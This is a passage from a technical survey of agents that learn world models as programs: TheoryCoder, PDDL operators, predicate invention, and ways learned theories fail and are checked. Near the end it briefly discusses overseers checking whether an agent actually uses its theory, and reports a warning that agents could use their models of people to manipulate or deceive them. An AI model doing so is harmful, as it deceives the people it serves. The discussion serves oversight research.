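In all these tests, the agent saw the hidden states after each episode. This was easy with the apple, because the robot knows its position once it finds it, but hidden states often can't be observed even afterward. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Pinductor, that learns without seeing them. It runs guesses about the hidden state through each candidate program and scores the program by how closely its predicted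 observations resemble the real ones.

Pinductor did about as well as Curtis and colleagues' method on the MiniGrid tasks and on an easy version of Minesweeper. It did worse on a task with stacks of blocks, winning 60% of episodes while the method that saw hidden states won all of them. Six and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the demonstrations, which didn't make clear what the gripper does at the edge of the row. The language model is also inconsistent. When they sent it the same request for this task 50 times, it wrote a correct model in 36% of its replies.

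Lehrach and colleagues faced the same problem with card games. In their hardest setting, the language model is given only one player's cards and moves. It writes a simulator and a function that guesses the hidden deals. They test both by running the guess through the simulator and checking that the result matches what the player saw.

| Game | Test accuracy when training shows hidden cards and moves | Test accuracy when it doesn't |
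|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 100% | 97% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 67% |
| Gin rummy | 54% | 10% |

Passing this test shows that a guess is possible, but not that it is likely. For example, an opponent who keeps raising probably has a good card, and the test doesn't take that into account.

### Fitting the numbers separately

Continuous motion adds another difficulty because the program needs exact constants as well as the right law. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) finds the law and the constants separately. A language model proposes six programs of different kinds, such as straight-line motion and rotation about a joint, each with up to 12 named constants. A numerical optimiser chooses the constants that minimise the squared prediction error on recorded play. The system keeps the program that best predicts several steps ahead on recordings it hasn't used for fitting. Because the programs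 are deterministic, this method tolerates noise but doesn't model it.

In one task, a planner has to move the tip of a two-part robot arm to a target. If the parts have lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ and the joint angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the tip is at

$$x = L_1\cos\alpha + L_2\cos(\alpha+\beta), \qquad y = L_1\sin\alpha + L_2\sin(\alpha+\beta).$$

One program the language model proposed contained this law but set both lengths to 1. The optimiser brought them within 3% of the true 0.12 metres. None of the programs from the six other methods that Bai and Xiong tested, including WorldCoder and PoE-World, contained a sine or cosine, so no choice of constants could have corrected them.

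| Language model | Best of the six other methods | Six proposals with fitted constants | With a list of textbook laws as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 49.6% | 83.6% | 86.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.4% | 49.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 36.4% | 16.4% | 84.4% |

The table shows how often the planner succeeded. It succeeded 16.4% of the time with a program that predicts no movement. Qwen3-Coder alone did no better because it never proposed the rotating joints. It proposed them once it could consult a list of 24 general laws of mechanics that it had written before seeing any task.

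Contact between objects was harder. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into place, no model produced by a single request succeeded more than 23% of the time, even though the block was already close enough to its goal in about a third of the starts. Bai and Xiong then had the language model write a general program for contact, test it on simple artificial scenes, and use it with shapes recovered from the recordings. This raised success to 92% with Qwen3.5, but only to 51% and 60% in single runs with the other two language models.

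A correct law also needs enough data to fit its parameters. In a task with two rooms and a wall between them, only 21 of 892 recorded transitions touched the wall. Adding a tested program for walls didn't help, because the optimiser put the wall in the wrong place and the planner still tried to cross the real one.

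## How do abstract actions make planning cheaper and knowledge reusable?

Even with a correct theory, the agent still has to search for a plan. With four keys to choose from, there are $4^{30}$, or about $10^{18}$, sequences of 30 steps. A simulator that tried a million sequences a second would need more than 36,000 years to try them all. If the agent knew what it had to achieve by the 10th step and by the 20th, it could search three 10-step stretches separately. That would be $3 \times 4^{10}$, or about three million, sequences, which the simulator could try in about three seconds.

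Many action sequences lead to the same state, and a planner needs to continue from each state only once, so planners rarely do as badly as the first figure suggests. But every movable object multiplies the number of states. Intermediate goals keep the search near its starting point, so the planner never reaches most of these states. People set such goals when they plan to "fetch the key" and "open the door" instead of planning each step.

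### Operators and predicates

Planning researchers call abstract actions of this kind operators. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Both consist of predicates, true-or-false statements such as "the agent is holding the red key". The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. As Kamale and Berenson (2026), in *PDDL-ART*, explain, a PDDL task has two parts. The domain contains the general rules, and the problem describes one situation with its objects, starting facts and goal. Here is a small example in simplified notation, with operators that Ahmed and colleagues wrote for BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions:

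```
DOMAIN
  pickup(key)
    precondition:  not holding(key)
    effect:        holding(key)
  unlock(door, key)
    precondition:  holding(key), unlocks(key, door), not unlocked(door)
    effect:        unlocked(door)

PROBLEM
  objects:  red_key, red_door
  start:    unlocks(red_key, red_door)
  goal:     unlocked(red_door)
```

The words in brackets in the domain are placeholders, so one operator covers every key and door. An abstract state is a set of facts, and any fact not in the set counts as false. If an operator adds the facts $A$ and deletes the facts $D$, it turns the state $s$ into

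$$(s \setminus D) \cup A.$$

At the start the agent isn't holding the key, so `unlock` is unavailable. `pickup(red_key)` makes `unlock` available, and `unlock` then reaches the goal. A classical planner finds this two-step plan by searching through sets of facts. Ahmed and colleagues use one called Fast Downward, and planners like it typically finish within a second in their games.

The plan doesn't specify details such as where the key is or how to get around a wall, so TheoryCoder works them out in a second search, using the learned Python transition function. From the current state, it simulates each possible key press, then each pair, and so on. It stops at the first state where a function called the checker confirms that the operator's effects hold, for instance that the agent has the red key. It then searches from that state for a way to carry out the next operator, and joins the resulting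 key presses together. This is bilevel planning, which roboticists have long used to combine decisions about tasks with decisions about movement.

Dividing the work like this is safe only if the agent can carry out every abstract plan. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) call this the downward refinement property in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*. It can fail in Sokoban, where the shortest way to store one box may leave the next one stuck. Ahmed and colleagues therefore gave their `push_to_hole` operator a second effect, that no box is stuck, and the low-level search rejects any route that leaves a box stuck.

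When the property holds, abstract actions can make planning much faster. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues turned recorded demonstrations into abstract rules such as "if you hold an object at its destination, put it down". These rules solved problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute, not counting the time the robot spent moving.

### TheoryCoder: operators written by hand

In the first TheoryCoder (2025), people wrote the operators, the tests for the predicates and the problem file for every level. The agent learned only the transition function. It took up to ten random actions, and GPT-4o wrote the function as a program from the record of those actions and an English description of the game. When a plan failed, the agent compared the predicted transitions with the real ones and sent GPT-4o the mismatches, grouped by the operator it had been carrying out, so that GPT-4o could repair the program.

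One of these repairs comes from the fifth level of Baba Is You, where the player has to form the rule "rock is flag". TheoryCoder's program did not predict that the rock would become a flag. GPT-4o received this mismatch under the label `form_rule` and added a function that turns rocks into flags. The label directed the model to the relevant part of the game, and Ahmed and colleagues found that it sometimes overlooked errors without such labels. The new function applies only to rocks and flags, so it would not cover "wall is key".

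Other repairs took several attempts. On the 11th level, a rock and a patch of goop destroy each other on contact. GPT-4o first removed only the rock, then made the goop vanish when the player touched it, then made an irrelevant change to the flag, and got the rule right on the fourth call.

If the mismatches don't reveal the error, TheoryCoder experiments. It lists the operators whose preconditions hold at the start of the level and tries them on different objects. A household robot in the kitchen would try cooking the chicken and then the salmon, but not folding clothes, which requires being in the bedroom. This is a cruder way to choose experiments than information gain because it includes operators whose results the agent already knows. Like EMPA's contact goals, it also limits experiments to events that the designers thought of.

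Ahmed and colleagues compared TheoryCoder with GPT-o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, which had to write out the key presses itself. Each agent could call its language model up to six times per level, and GPT-o1 received the results of its failed plans before trying again. TheoryCoder solved every level.

| Game | Levels | Levels GPT-o1 failed | Calls, GPT-o1 | Calls, TheoryCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
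| Sokoban | 5 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Push Boulders | 4 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 5 | 49 | 2 |
| Baba Is You | 13 | 5 | 39 | 7 |

In Sokoban and Push Boulders, two games that Ahmed and colleagues chose because EMPA had done poorly on them, GPT-4o wrote a correct program on the first call and TheoryCoder reused it on all later levels. Some of the difference in calls comes from the setup of the comparison, because GPT-o1 has to plan each level afresh. Even if it planned perfectly, it would have needed 39 calls for the 39 levels, while TheoryCoder needed 11. Ahmed and colleagues measure sample efficiency by the number of calls, which leaves out the agent's actions in the game and the time it spends searching.

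In Baba Is You, GPT-o1 failed five levels, and it still failed four when it was also given the correct transition function and an abstract plan that would win. It therefore lacked a reliable way to work out the consequences of the rules step by step, even when it had the rules. TheoryCoder works them out by running its transition function as a program.

### How much time the operators save

To measure what the operators contribute, Ahmed and colleagues had TheoryCoder plan without them, using the same transition function and a 500-second limit.

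| Level | With operators | Without operators |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban 1 | 25 s | over 500 s |
| Sokoban 2 | 0.4 s | 150 s |
| Sokoban 3 | 0.1 s | 2.6 s |
| Push Boulders 2 | 30 s | 433 s |
| Push Boulders 3 | 435 s | over 500 s |
| Push Boulders 4 | 8 s | 60 s |

The gains are large on most levels, but some of these gains come from human insight into the particular level. In Push Boulders, the operator moves the player from one region of the maze to the next through a narrow passage. Someone has to divide the maze into regions and list which ones connect, so the agent receives part of the route before it starts to plan. Even with this help, the agent searched for more than seven minutes on the third level.

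Hand-written operators can also include advice on how to solve a task. In BabyAI, GPT-o1 often dropped a key in a doorway and blocked its own path. TheoryCoder's `drop` operator specifies that the dropped object is not near a door, so its planner could not make this mistake. The comparison with GPT-o1 therefore partly reflects the engineers' knowledge of BabyAI.

Ahmed and colleagues also moved the program that TheoryCoder had learned in one implementation of Baba Is You to another with different graphics and goal objects. The agent solved all 40 levels there with no further learning. Both implementations have the same basic rules, so the result shows transfer to new layouts and objects but not to a new kind of game.

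### TheoryCoder-2: operators written by the model

TheoryCoder-2 (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) removed much of the handwork. Before the agent acts, GPT-4o reads the starting state and writes the operators, the predicates and the problem file. GPT-4o later writes a Python test for each predicate, and the low-level search uses these tests to check whether an operator has succeeded. On later tasks, the agent keeps its library of operators, writes a new problem file and adds an operator only if it needs one.

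The researchers arranged 13 tasks in order of difficulty. In the first, a labyrinth, the model wrote an operator called `moveontop`, which the agent reused in a maze and a simple Sokoban level. The agent then learned to pick up keys and unlock doors in two BabyAI tasks, and needed both skills in three larger BabyAI levels. The last five tasks formed a separate sequence in MiniHack, a set of small dungeons.

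The main measure was the number of tokens each agent used. The baselines included o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025 that planned the key presses directly, and WorldCoder, which has no operators.

| Tasks | TheoryCoder-2 | o4-mini alone | WorldCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, maze, Sokoban | 48,286 | 11,299 | 132,129 |
| BabyAI: pick up, unlock | 41,704 | 8,110 | 115,951 |
| BabyAI: three combined-skill levels | 6,943 | 120,724 | 359,905 |
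| MiniHack: five tasks | 24,596 | 17,093 | 70,309 |

Ahmed and colleagues report totals of 121,529 tokens for TheoryCoder-2, 157,206 for o4-mini and 437,719 for WorldCoder. The WorldCoder total omits two of the combined-skill levels. The individual task figures, including those two levels, add up to 678,294, so TheoryCoder-2's advantage over WorldCoder is larger than the reported totals show.

The plain reasoning model, o4-mini, used fewer tokens than TheoryCoder-2 on seven of the 13 tasks, including the first five. After those five, TheoryCoder-2 had used about 90,000 tokens and o4-mini about 19,000. TheoryCoder-2 benefited from its library on the combined-skill levels, where it needed 2,000 to 2,500 tokens per level and o4-mini needed 30,000 to 50,000. After two of these levels, TheoryCoder-2 had used fewer tokens overall. An agent that will face only a few simple tasks would use fewer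 tokens without a library.

Every agent failed the second combined-skill level, and only TheoryCoder-2 solved both of the others. It was also faster, since o4-mini at its highest reasoning effort often took about three minutes to answer on these levels.

TheoryCoder-2 saved tokens by keeping its operators from one task to the next. When it had to start every task with an empty library, it solved the same tasks but used about 45,000 tokens on each combined-skill level, and its total rose to 268,241. Another agent, which wrote new PDDL files for each task and had no Python theory, used 443,307. Writing the operators anew each time took more tokens than asking o4-mini for a plan. On three MiniHack tasks TheoryCoder-2 used no tokens, but neither did WorldCoder, so a Python theory can carry over to a new layout without abstract actions.

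GPT-o1, GPT-4o and o4-mini date from 2024 and 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then. The results show what operators add to models of that strength, but not whether a current model would need operators on levels of this size.

### What people still supply

TheoryCoder-2 receives the state as text, with names such as "red_key" and "locked_blue_door". It also gets a short description of each game, which can be detailed. For a MiniHack task with a magic wand, the description lists the key presses that fire it, in order, and recommends standing about five squares from the monster. Ahmed and colleagues present the operator that the agent learned there, `attack`, as one compact action that includes picking up the wand, aiming and firing, but the agent didn't have to discover how the wand works.

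The prompt also contains three example operators, for placing a mug on a table, eating an apple and clearing a blocked window. Ahmed and colleagues say that the examples are unrelated to the games and show the right level of detail, because language models tend to write operators that are too fine or too coarse. But the mug example is closer to the games than this suggests. It defines a predicate called `ontop` and explains that the mug will overlap with the table, and the model's first operator, `moveontop`, has almost the same name and meaning.

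The researchers also chose the order of the tasks, although the experiment with empty libraries shows that this affects efficiency more than success. Their representation of the state mattered more. In BabyAI, they first represented a door as one object when closed and another when open. GPT-4o then wrote incorrect predicate tests, for instance by treating an open door as absent from the state. When the researchers instead represented the door as a single object with properties for "closed" and "locked", the tests were consistently correct. An engineer who knows the game can spot such a problem quickly, but the agent could not change its own input.

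### Which abstractions are worth keeping

A library that keeps every operator would soon fill with ones that worked once. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose keeping a predicate or operator only if it makes new goals achievable. Their system has a language model propose candidates and gives each one the score

$$V = q\sum_{g}\big[\,p(g \mid \text{with}) - p(g \mid \text{without})\,\big] - \lambda c.$$

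Here $q$ estimates how reliably the candidate works, and the sum runs over practice goals that the candidate might unlock. The two probabilities are the agent's success rates on a goal with and without the candidate, $c$ is the candidate's size, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for size. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 and the total size penalty is 1. An operator that raises the success rate from 0 to 1 on four goals scores 2.6. An operator that does this for only one goal scores −0.1, and the system discards it. In BabyAI, the system kept an operator for walking to an object and grabbing it, and rejected one for picking up whatever was at position (4, 2), even though the rejected operator had worked.

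Dai and colleagues tested whether this selection mattered by comparing their system with a version that kept every reliable candidate. On new BabyAI levels, the selective system succeeded 47% of the time and the other version 3%. On new Zelda levels, the figures were 48% and 6%. The selective system's BabyAI library was also less than half the size of WorldCoder's code.

The score depends on the practice goals, which the language model also writes. In one new BabyAI environment, the agent had to move one object next to a second and a third next to a fourth. No method succeeded more than 15% of the time. All the practice goals had involved single objects, so a predicate for "next to" could not be added to the library, even if the model proposed it. The first TheoryCoder had a hand-written `put_next_to` operator for BabyAI.

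### Inventing predicates for robots

A robot has to decide from camera images and joint positions whether it is holding a jug, so inventing a predicate also means inventing a test for it. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) distinguishes visual predicates, which need an image, from those a program can compute using the positions and features of objects.

In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model writes predicates as Python functions, which can themselves query such a model. The function for "holding" first checks whether the gripper's fingers are open and returns false if they are. Otherwise it crops the camera image to the gripper and the block and asks the model whether the robot is holding that block. Other predicates build on existing ones. For example, a block counts as being on a plate if it lies directly on the plate or on another block that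 is on the plate.

The robot starts with almost empty operators and learns from its failures. The model compares states where a skill worked with states where it didn't and proposes predicates that might explain the difference. Many proposals are useless, and too many predicates would overfit the few examples, so the system adds them one at a time. For each set of predicates, it learns operators and scores the operators by how well they predict which skills will succeed, favoring small sets.

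In five simulated settings, the robot practised on 5 to 20 tasks and then faced new ones with more objects. It solved nearly all of them, about as many as a planner with hand-made predicates. In one setting, a machine works only if the two sides of a balance hold the same number of blocks, and the robot had to infer this rule. A version that could use only object features, without images or derived predicates, struggled in that setting and also couldn't tell reliably whether a jug was inside a coffee machine. The designers still provided the motor skills, such as picking and placing, and basic features of the objects.

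Ordinary operators also treat every change as an immediate result of the agent's actions, so they can't represent a kettle that keeps heating while the robot chops vegetables. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds processes that run by themselves. Each has a condition that starts it, a condition that must hold throughout, an effect, and a probability distribution over the delay before the effect. The planner can then include waiting as an action. A language model proposes the conditions, and the system chooses among them using a Bayesian score, much as EMPA chose among motion types. Without these proposals, there were sometimes as many as $2^{50}$ possible conditions to consider.

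From one or two demonstrations and at most three rounds of practice, the robot learned to topple rows of dominoes and to steer a ball with fans. It solved almost all new tasks in three of five settings and more than 80% in the other two. Timing was essential, as the robot solved almost nothing when the researchers gave hand-made processes the same delay throughout. The learned theories had gaps. In a task with a tap, the robot learned that water spills if there is no jug under the tap, but not that it spills when the jug is full.

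Kamale and Berenson compared planning with operators to direct planning by a much more recent language model, GPT-5.5. Their system has GPT-5.5 write a complete PDDL domain and problem from one demonstration, then corrects both files in several stages. It produced correct plans in 93.3% of trials on six engine-maintenance and kitchen tasks. When GPT-5.5 reasoned in text and wrote the plan directly, it succeeded in 78.3% of trials and did as well as the full system on three of the six tasks. Without the corrections, the PDDL files led to correct plans in only 55% of trials.

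The oil-change task shows why the corrections matter. The cap starts on the engine and must be back on at the end. A goal that mentions only the cap's position is already true at the start, so the planner returns an empty plan. To avoid this, the model has to invent a predicate for "the cap has been opened once". Kamale and Berenson note that each domain contains only the predicates and actions of the demonstrated task, so these operators make planning more reliable but do not yet give the robot a library it can reuse on other tasks.

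## How does a learned theory go wrong?

In the oil-change task, a missing predicate made the planner return an empty plan, an obvious sign of an error. Other errors are harder to notice because the program may still run, and even reproduce everything the agent has seen, while the agent plans with a false rule.

### Words that mislead

A language model that writes a theory relies on what words usually mean. This helped WorldCoder guess how keys and doors work. In *Baba in Wonderland*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2026) removed this help and measured how much worse the results were.

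Researchers used Baba Is You, a game in which rows of word blocks such as "wall is stop" set the rules. They replaced each of the game's twelve property words with an unrelated word. "Stop" became "eat", "push" became "grow", "you" became "strange" and "win" became "shrink". The game worked as before. The agent received no dictionary or description of the rules, but each new word always had the same effect, so an agent could learn it from play.

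The agents played 32 levels, and GPT-5.4 wrote the programs. Seo and colleagues then tested each program on 2,476 moves from human solutions, counting a prediction as correct only if the whole next state was right. Many of these moves are ordinary steps, so they also computed a balanced score from 595 moves, one for each distinct effect.

| Agent | Original words: all moves, balanced | Replaced words: all moves, balanced |
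|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | 0.920, 0.862 | 0.568, 0.198 |
| WorldCoder, continuing after a failed repair | not tested | 0.869, 0.755 |
| Alice | 0.993, 0.992 | 0.982, 0.973 |

A stopping rule caused much of WorldCoder's collapse in the first row. The rule ended a run after 15 failed attempts at the same repair, which happened after 57 of the 100 permitted calls to the language model. With all 100 calls, WorldCoder recovered most of the loss, but it still scored about 5 points lower than with the original words, and 11 points lower on the balanced measure. Each figure comes from a single run.

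In one test move, Baba walks into a rock with a piece of jelly behind it, and both should slide along. WorldCoder's program had no rule for this. Programs from two other methods, GIF-MCTS and the one Lehrach and colleagues used for board games, contained general code for pushing but did not connect it to the word "grow". The language model already had the right rule but needed evidence about when to apply it, which the words had previously provided.

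### Learning from failed repairs

WorldCoder got stuck because each repair that fixed the newest failure broke predictions that had been right. One could show the language model every past transition that the new program must preserve, but the record soon becomes too long for a prompt. Alice, the agent that Seo and colleagues built, uses its failed repairs to choose a few. It works in four steps:

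1. When the program mispredicts a transition, the language model writes a new candidate.
2. Alice runs the candidate on the whole record. It accepts the candidate only if it predicts the new transition and everything the old program had predicted correctly.
3. If the candidate predicts the new transition but loses some old ones, Alice rejects it and looks at the losses. Suppose a group of transitions had seemed to follow one rule, and the candidate gets some of them right and others wrong. The old program may have merged two different cases, so Alice splits the group in two.
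4. The next prompt includes up to three of the lost transitions, each from a different group.

In one level, Baba moved right and pushed two word blocks, "is" and "late". Alice's program could move Baba but had no rule for pushing words. The first candidate revision moved the words correctly, but on an earlier level, where Baba had only walked left, it also moved a nearby tile and a wall. The old program had treated both cases as "Baba moves one square". Alice added the earlier move to the prompt, and the next candidate passed.

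Showing more examples improved accuracy, and varying them improved it further. In a test on fixed recordings, showing one lost transition per prompt gave a balanced accuracy of 0.621. Showing up to three from the same group gave 0.809, and up to three from different groups gave 0.932.

Alice also uses the groups to explore, preferring untried moves that look unlike anything in the record or that probably belong to a small group. The groups partly replace EMPA's list of untried contacts, which an agent that writes Python can't make.

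A candidate can also fail because of an ordinary bug, and then the split doesn't mark a real difference in the rules. This may be why only about 79% of transitions with the same effect stayed together with the replaced words, compared with 98% with the original words. Alice also needed 100 calls instead of 26, and its final program still missed rare cases. An "open" object and a "shut" one should destroy each other when they meet, but the program applied this only to objects that the player moved directly, so it missed a star that another block had pushed into a wall. The method also requires a deterministic game with a symbolic state, because it checks every prediction exactly.

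### Rules that contradict habit

A language model can also go wrong when a rule contradicts what it has learned, even if it understands every word. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic inertia and also uses Baba Is You, with rules such as "lava is safe" and "wall is you".

In the first test, models predicted the next viable move. Each model's score was the probability it gave the answer that follows from the rules minus the probability it gave the answer that follows from habit. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored −0.18 when the rules were in English, worse than the 8-billion-parameter version, but +0.29 when the rules were in code.

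Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more trouble overriding habit when they reason in English. Their own gameplay tests only partly support this. On levels whose rules contradict habit, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters solved 20% when it reasoned step by step, while the 7-billion-parameter version solved 7%. The table gives results for some of the other systems.

| System | Rules fit habit | Rules contradict habit | Rules change during the level |
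|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a script to solve the level | 71% | 31% | 28% |
| TheoryCoder with GPT-4o | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| Xu and colleagues' trained model | 93% | 76% | 62% |
| People, after a tutorial video | 96% | 82% | 78% |

TheoryCoder, using GPT-4o, did better than the much newer Gemini 3 Pro on the two harder sets. This suggests that it helps to write down the rules first and leave the choice of moves to a planner.

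Xu and colleagues' own system is a model with only 7 billion parameters that writes the transition function for a planner to search. They trained it on about 600 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair show the same board, but one might have the rule "wall is stop" and the other "wall is pass", each with its correct program. The model therefore has to read the rule to tell which program is right. On the levels that contradict habit, it scored 76%, compared with 60% after ordinary training. However, the training and test levels come from the same benchmark, and such pairs may be hard to produce outside puzzle games.

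A language model can also add rules that don't exist. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), every model tested added more structure than it left out. For a case with two bid levels, one model's program included bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the case excluded invented amounts, and grew to 101 states. A planner that searches this program may choose a bid that the real game does not allow.

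### What replay verification can show

Suppose an agent watches a guard for ten steps. The guard starts on square 0 and moves one square to the right each time. Here are two programs for the guard:

```python
def guard_a(x, step):
    return x + 1

def guard_b(x, step):
    if step <= 10:
        return x + 1
    return x - 1
```

Both reproduce all ten observations exactly. On the eleventh step, the first predicts square 11 and the second predicts square 9, so an agent that plans to walk behind the guard may run into it.

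Replay verification can prove a program wrong but can't prove it right, because many false programs also fit the recorded observations. If the guard turns back on the eleventh step, the agent can discard the first program. The second program fits all eleven observations, but so does one in which the guard turns because it has reached square 10. These two programs make the same predictions until the guard starts from another square.

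Aguilar Martín proves a general version of this for a rule that never took effect in the recorded transitions. A program with the rule and one without it give the same output on every recorded transition, so no score based on those outputs can favour the right one. Preferring the right program requires a prior or a description of the game.

One such prior is simplicity. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, regularly prompted an agent to replace special cases in its theory with shared rules, but notes that simplifying too early can damage a partly correct theory. In the example above, an agent that prefers short programs picks the first guard, a sensible guess that is wrong if the guard is on patrol.

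Another safeguard is to test on data that the language model hasn't used. Dong and colleagues run each candidate on recorded play that they held back, and keep the most accurate. Such a test also supports a guarantee. If more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of random games would expose an error, the chance that $N$ fresh games all miss it is below $e^{-\epsilon N}$. A program that passes therefore has, with 95% confidence,

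$$\epsilon \le \frac{\ln 20}{N}.$$

With 2,000 games, this is about 0.15%. The guarantee doesn't hold if the same games also guided the repairs, because the program could have memorised them. The guarantee also applies only to the kind of play tested, which here was random games.

None of this is needed if someone can write down all the rules in advance. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports programs that exactly reproduced all 24 test simulations, each 20 steps long. Any remaining error then comes from the written specification or from how the system perceives the scene. An agent in an unfamiliar game has no such specification.

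### Accurate programs that lose

Aguilar Martín's war game shows how a program can pass a test on random play and still lose. Each side has infantry, cavalry and a general on a board of 25 squares, and wins by capturing the enemy general. If both generals survive for 100 moves, a tiebreak he added gives the win to the side with more pieces. In one measurement, 43% of games between competent planners lasted that long, compared with 3% of random games. In another, the share for competent planners was 28%. Both figures are hard to reconcile with his estimate that the tiebreak decides about half of competent games.

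He made the program that won only 40% of its games against the full version by removing just the tiebreak from a correct program. He also had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from rules that omitted the tiebreak. Nine passed the test on random games, and the tiebreak never came up in the games used to test them. These nine won 34.5% of their games, so they probably had other errors too. When the model wrote 20 programs from the full rules, all of them passed, and they won 47.1% of their games.

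Such cases may be uncommon. When Aguilar Martín gave the model complete rules for three games, every program that passed the test was also at least 99% accurate on the positions the planner reached. He also tried several extra rules in Connect Four, and every one that mattered to a planner came up often in random games. The problem arises when skilled play leads to positions that random play rarely reaches.

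A test on the planner's own games can detect the missing tiebreak, but detecting it didn't lead to a repair. With 54 real examples of the tiebreak, the programs reached 95.9% accuracy and still lacked the rule. With 120 artificial positions, most of which showed the tiebreak deciding the game, GPT-5.4's program fell to 0.4% accuracy. GPT-5.4 did learn most of the rules of Baba Is You from transitions alone when it worked within Alice, possibly because Alice had no written rules for the evidence to contradict. In one of Aguilar Martín's smaller tests, Claude Sonnet noticed the conflicting positions and kept its program because it "already matched the specification".

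A program can also be wrong about what the players know. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon, in which each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. On each of eight turns, a player chooses between two moves. One is safe for their type and the other loses the game, so a player's moves reveal their type. After the last turn, each player guesses the other's type. If both players choose moves at random, they both survive to the guess in only one of every $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ games on average.

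He then wrote a program that was correct except that it reversed the inferred type in the final round. It made no errors in 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games, but lost all 1,200 games against a correct program, whereas two correct programs always draw. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random games with one between competent planners, the test found four errors and rejected the program. He designed both the game and the error by hand, so Beacon shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is common.

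Testing only a simulator's move predictions misses errors about what each player can see. In a version of tic-tac-toe where neither player can see the centre square, GPT-5.4 wrote a simulator without being told that the square was hidden. The simulator predicted every move correctly, but its account of what each player sees was right only 2% of the time. The recorded moves show the full board, so they contain no information about what is hidden.

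The harm has an upper limit. Suppose a program is wrong only about some set of situations $E$. If the planner never simulates one of them, it plays exactly as it would with a perfect program. So

$$\text{loss in win rate} \;\le\; P(\text{the planner's search enters } E \text{ during a game}).$$

An error in a part of the game that the planner never considers does no harm. But when an error makes a position look better than it is, the planner tends to head for that position. If a program omits the rule that lava kills, the planner will take a short cut through lava.

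A more accurate program also doesn't guarantee that the agent has found the goal. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tested an agent on 25 ARC-AGI-3 games. When the system repaired the agent's program after every failed check, the program reproduced the recorded transitions much more accurately than when the agent decided when to ask for a repair, but the agent's score was lower, at 83.07 out of 100 compared with 88.49. Each version was run once with Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models score close to 100 with either version.

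### What a person can check

A written theory at least lets people look for such errors. Seo and colleagues examined three of Alice's mistakes and traced each to a gap in the code, such as the check that covered only objects the player moved. A programmer could fix that without retraining anything. Errors become harder to find and fix when programs grow to thousands of lines, as PoE-World's did.

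Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose making readability a design requirement, so that people can understand an agent's behaviour from its model of the world. They also propose that agents infer other people's world models. Their framework, active inference, treats a person's model as a description of how things should go, so it includes the person's preferences. It measures harm to a person as

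$$-\log P(\text{what the person experiences}),$$

where the probability comes from that person's own model. If an assistant does something to which the person's model gives a probability of 0.5, the harm is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The measure makes sense only if people expect what they want, and people often expect things they would rather avoid.

Da Costa and colleagues present a proposal without experiments. They say that no one has yet developed agents that can represent other agents with different world models. They also warn that an agent could use its understanding of people to manipulate or deceive them.

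Reading a theory is a poor way to find a missing rule. Someone who has never heard of the tiebreak could read the whole war game program and find nothing wrong with it. So an overseer also needs to test the theory in new situations, especially those the agent's plans lead to.

The overseer must also check that the agent uses the theory. EMPA and TheoryCoder choose their actions by searching their theories, so the rules and the goal largely explain what they do. A coding agent can write a theory and then act without consulting it, and Tycho's design explicitly allows this. Lehmann and colleagues therefore record whether the agent ran its program before acting and whether it followed the resulting plan exactly.

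Rodionov's system includes a tool that helps with both checks, although his prompts don't tell the agent to use it. The tool predicts the result of the next action, carries it out, and cancels the rest of the plan if the prediction was wrong. It can catch a false rule the first time it matters, but only after the agent has acted on it, which is too late if the action can't be undone.

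## Do strong language-model agents still need an explicit theory?

EMPA can't play without its theory, but a coding agent built on a strong language model can work out a game in its private reasoning or in a page of notes, without writing a simulator. Since March 2026, researchers have compared these approaches mainly on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Courtis and colleagues tested OPINE-World.

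### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed by hand. At each step, the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules, the goal or which cells form an object, and it gets a reward only for completing a level. Later levels add new mechanics.

Courtis and colleagues describe one of the simpler games. Clicking a cell changes it to the next colour in a fixed sequence, and nearby squares show the colour each cell must become. On later levels, a click also changes some neighbouring cells. The player has 4,096 places to click and must discover what a click does, that the squares are instructions, and that matching them wins.

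The official score is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ and the agent used $a_l$ actions, the level scores

$$s_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline, and 0 for an unfinished level. Later levels count for more, so a game with $L$ levels scores

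$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\, s_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l}.$$

The agent's RHAE is the average over all games, usually written as a percentage. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. One that matches people on the first level of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or 4.8%, on that game.

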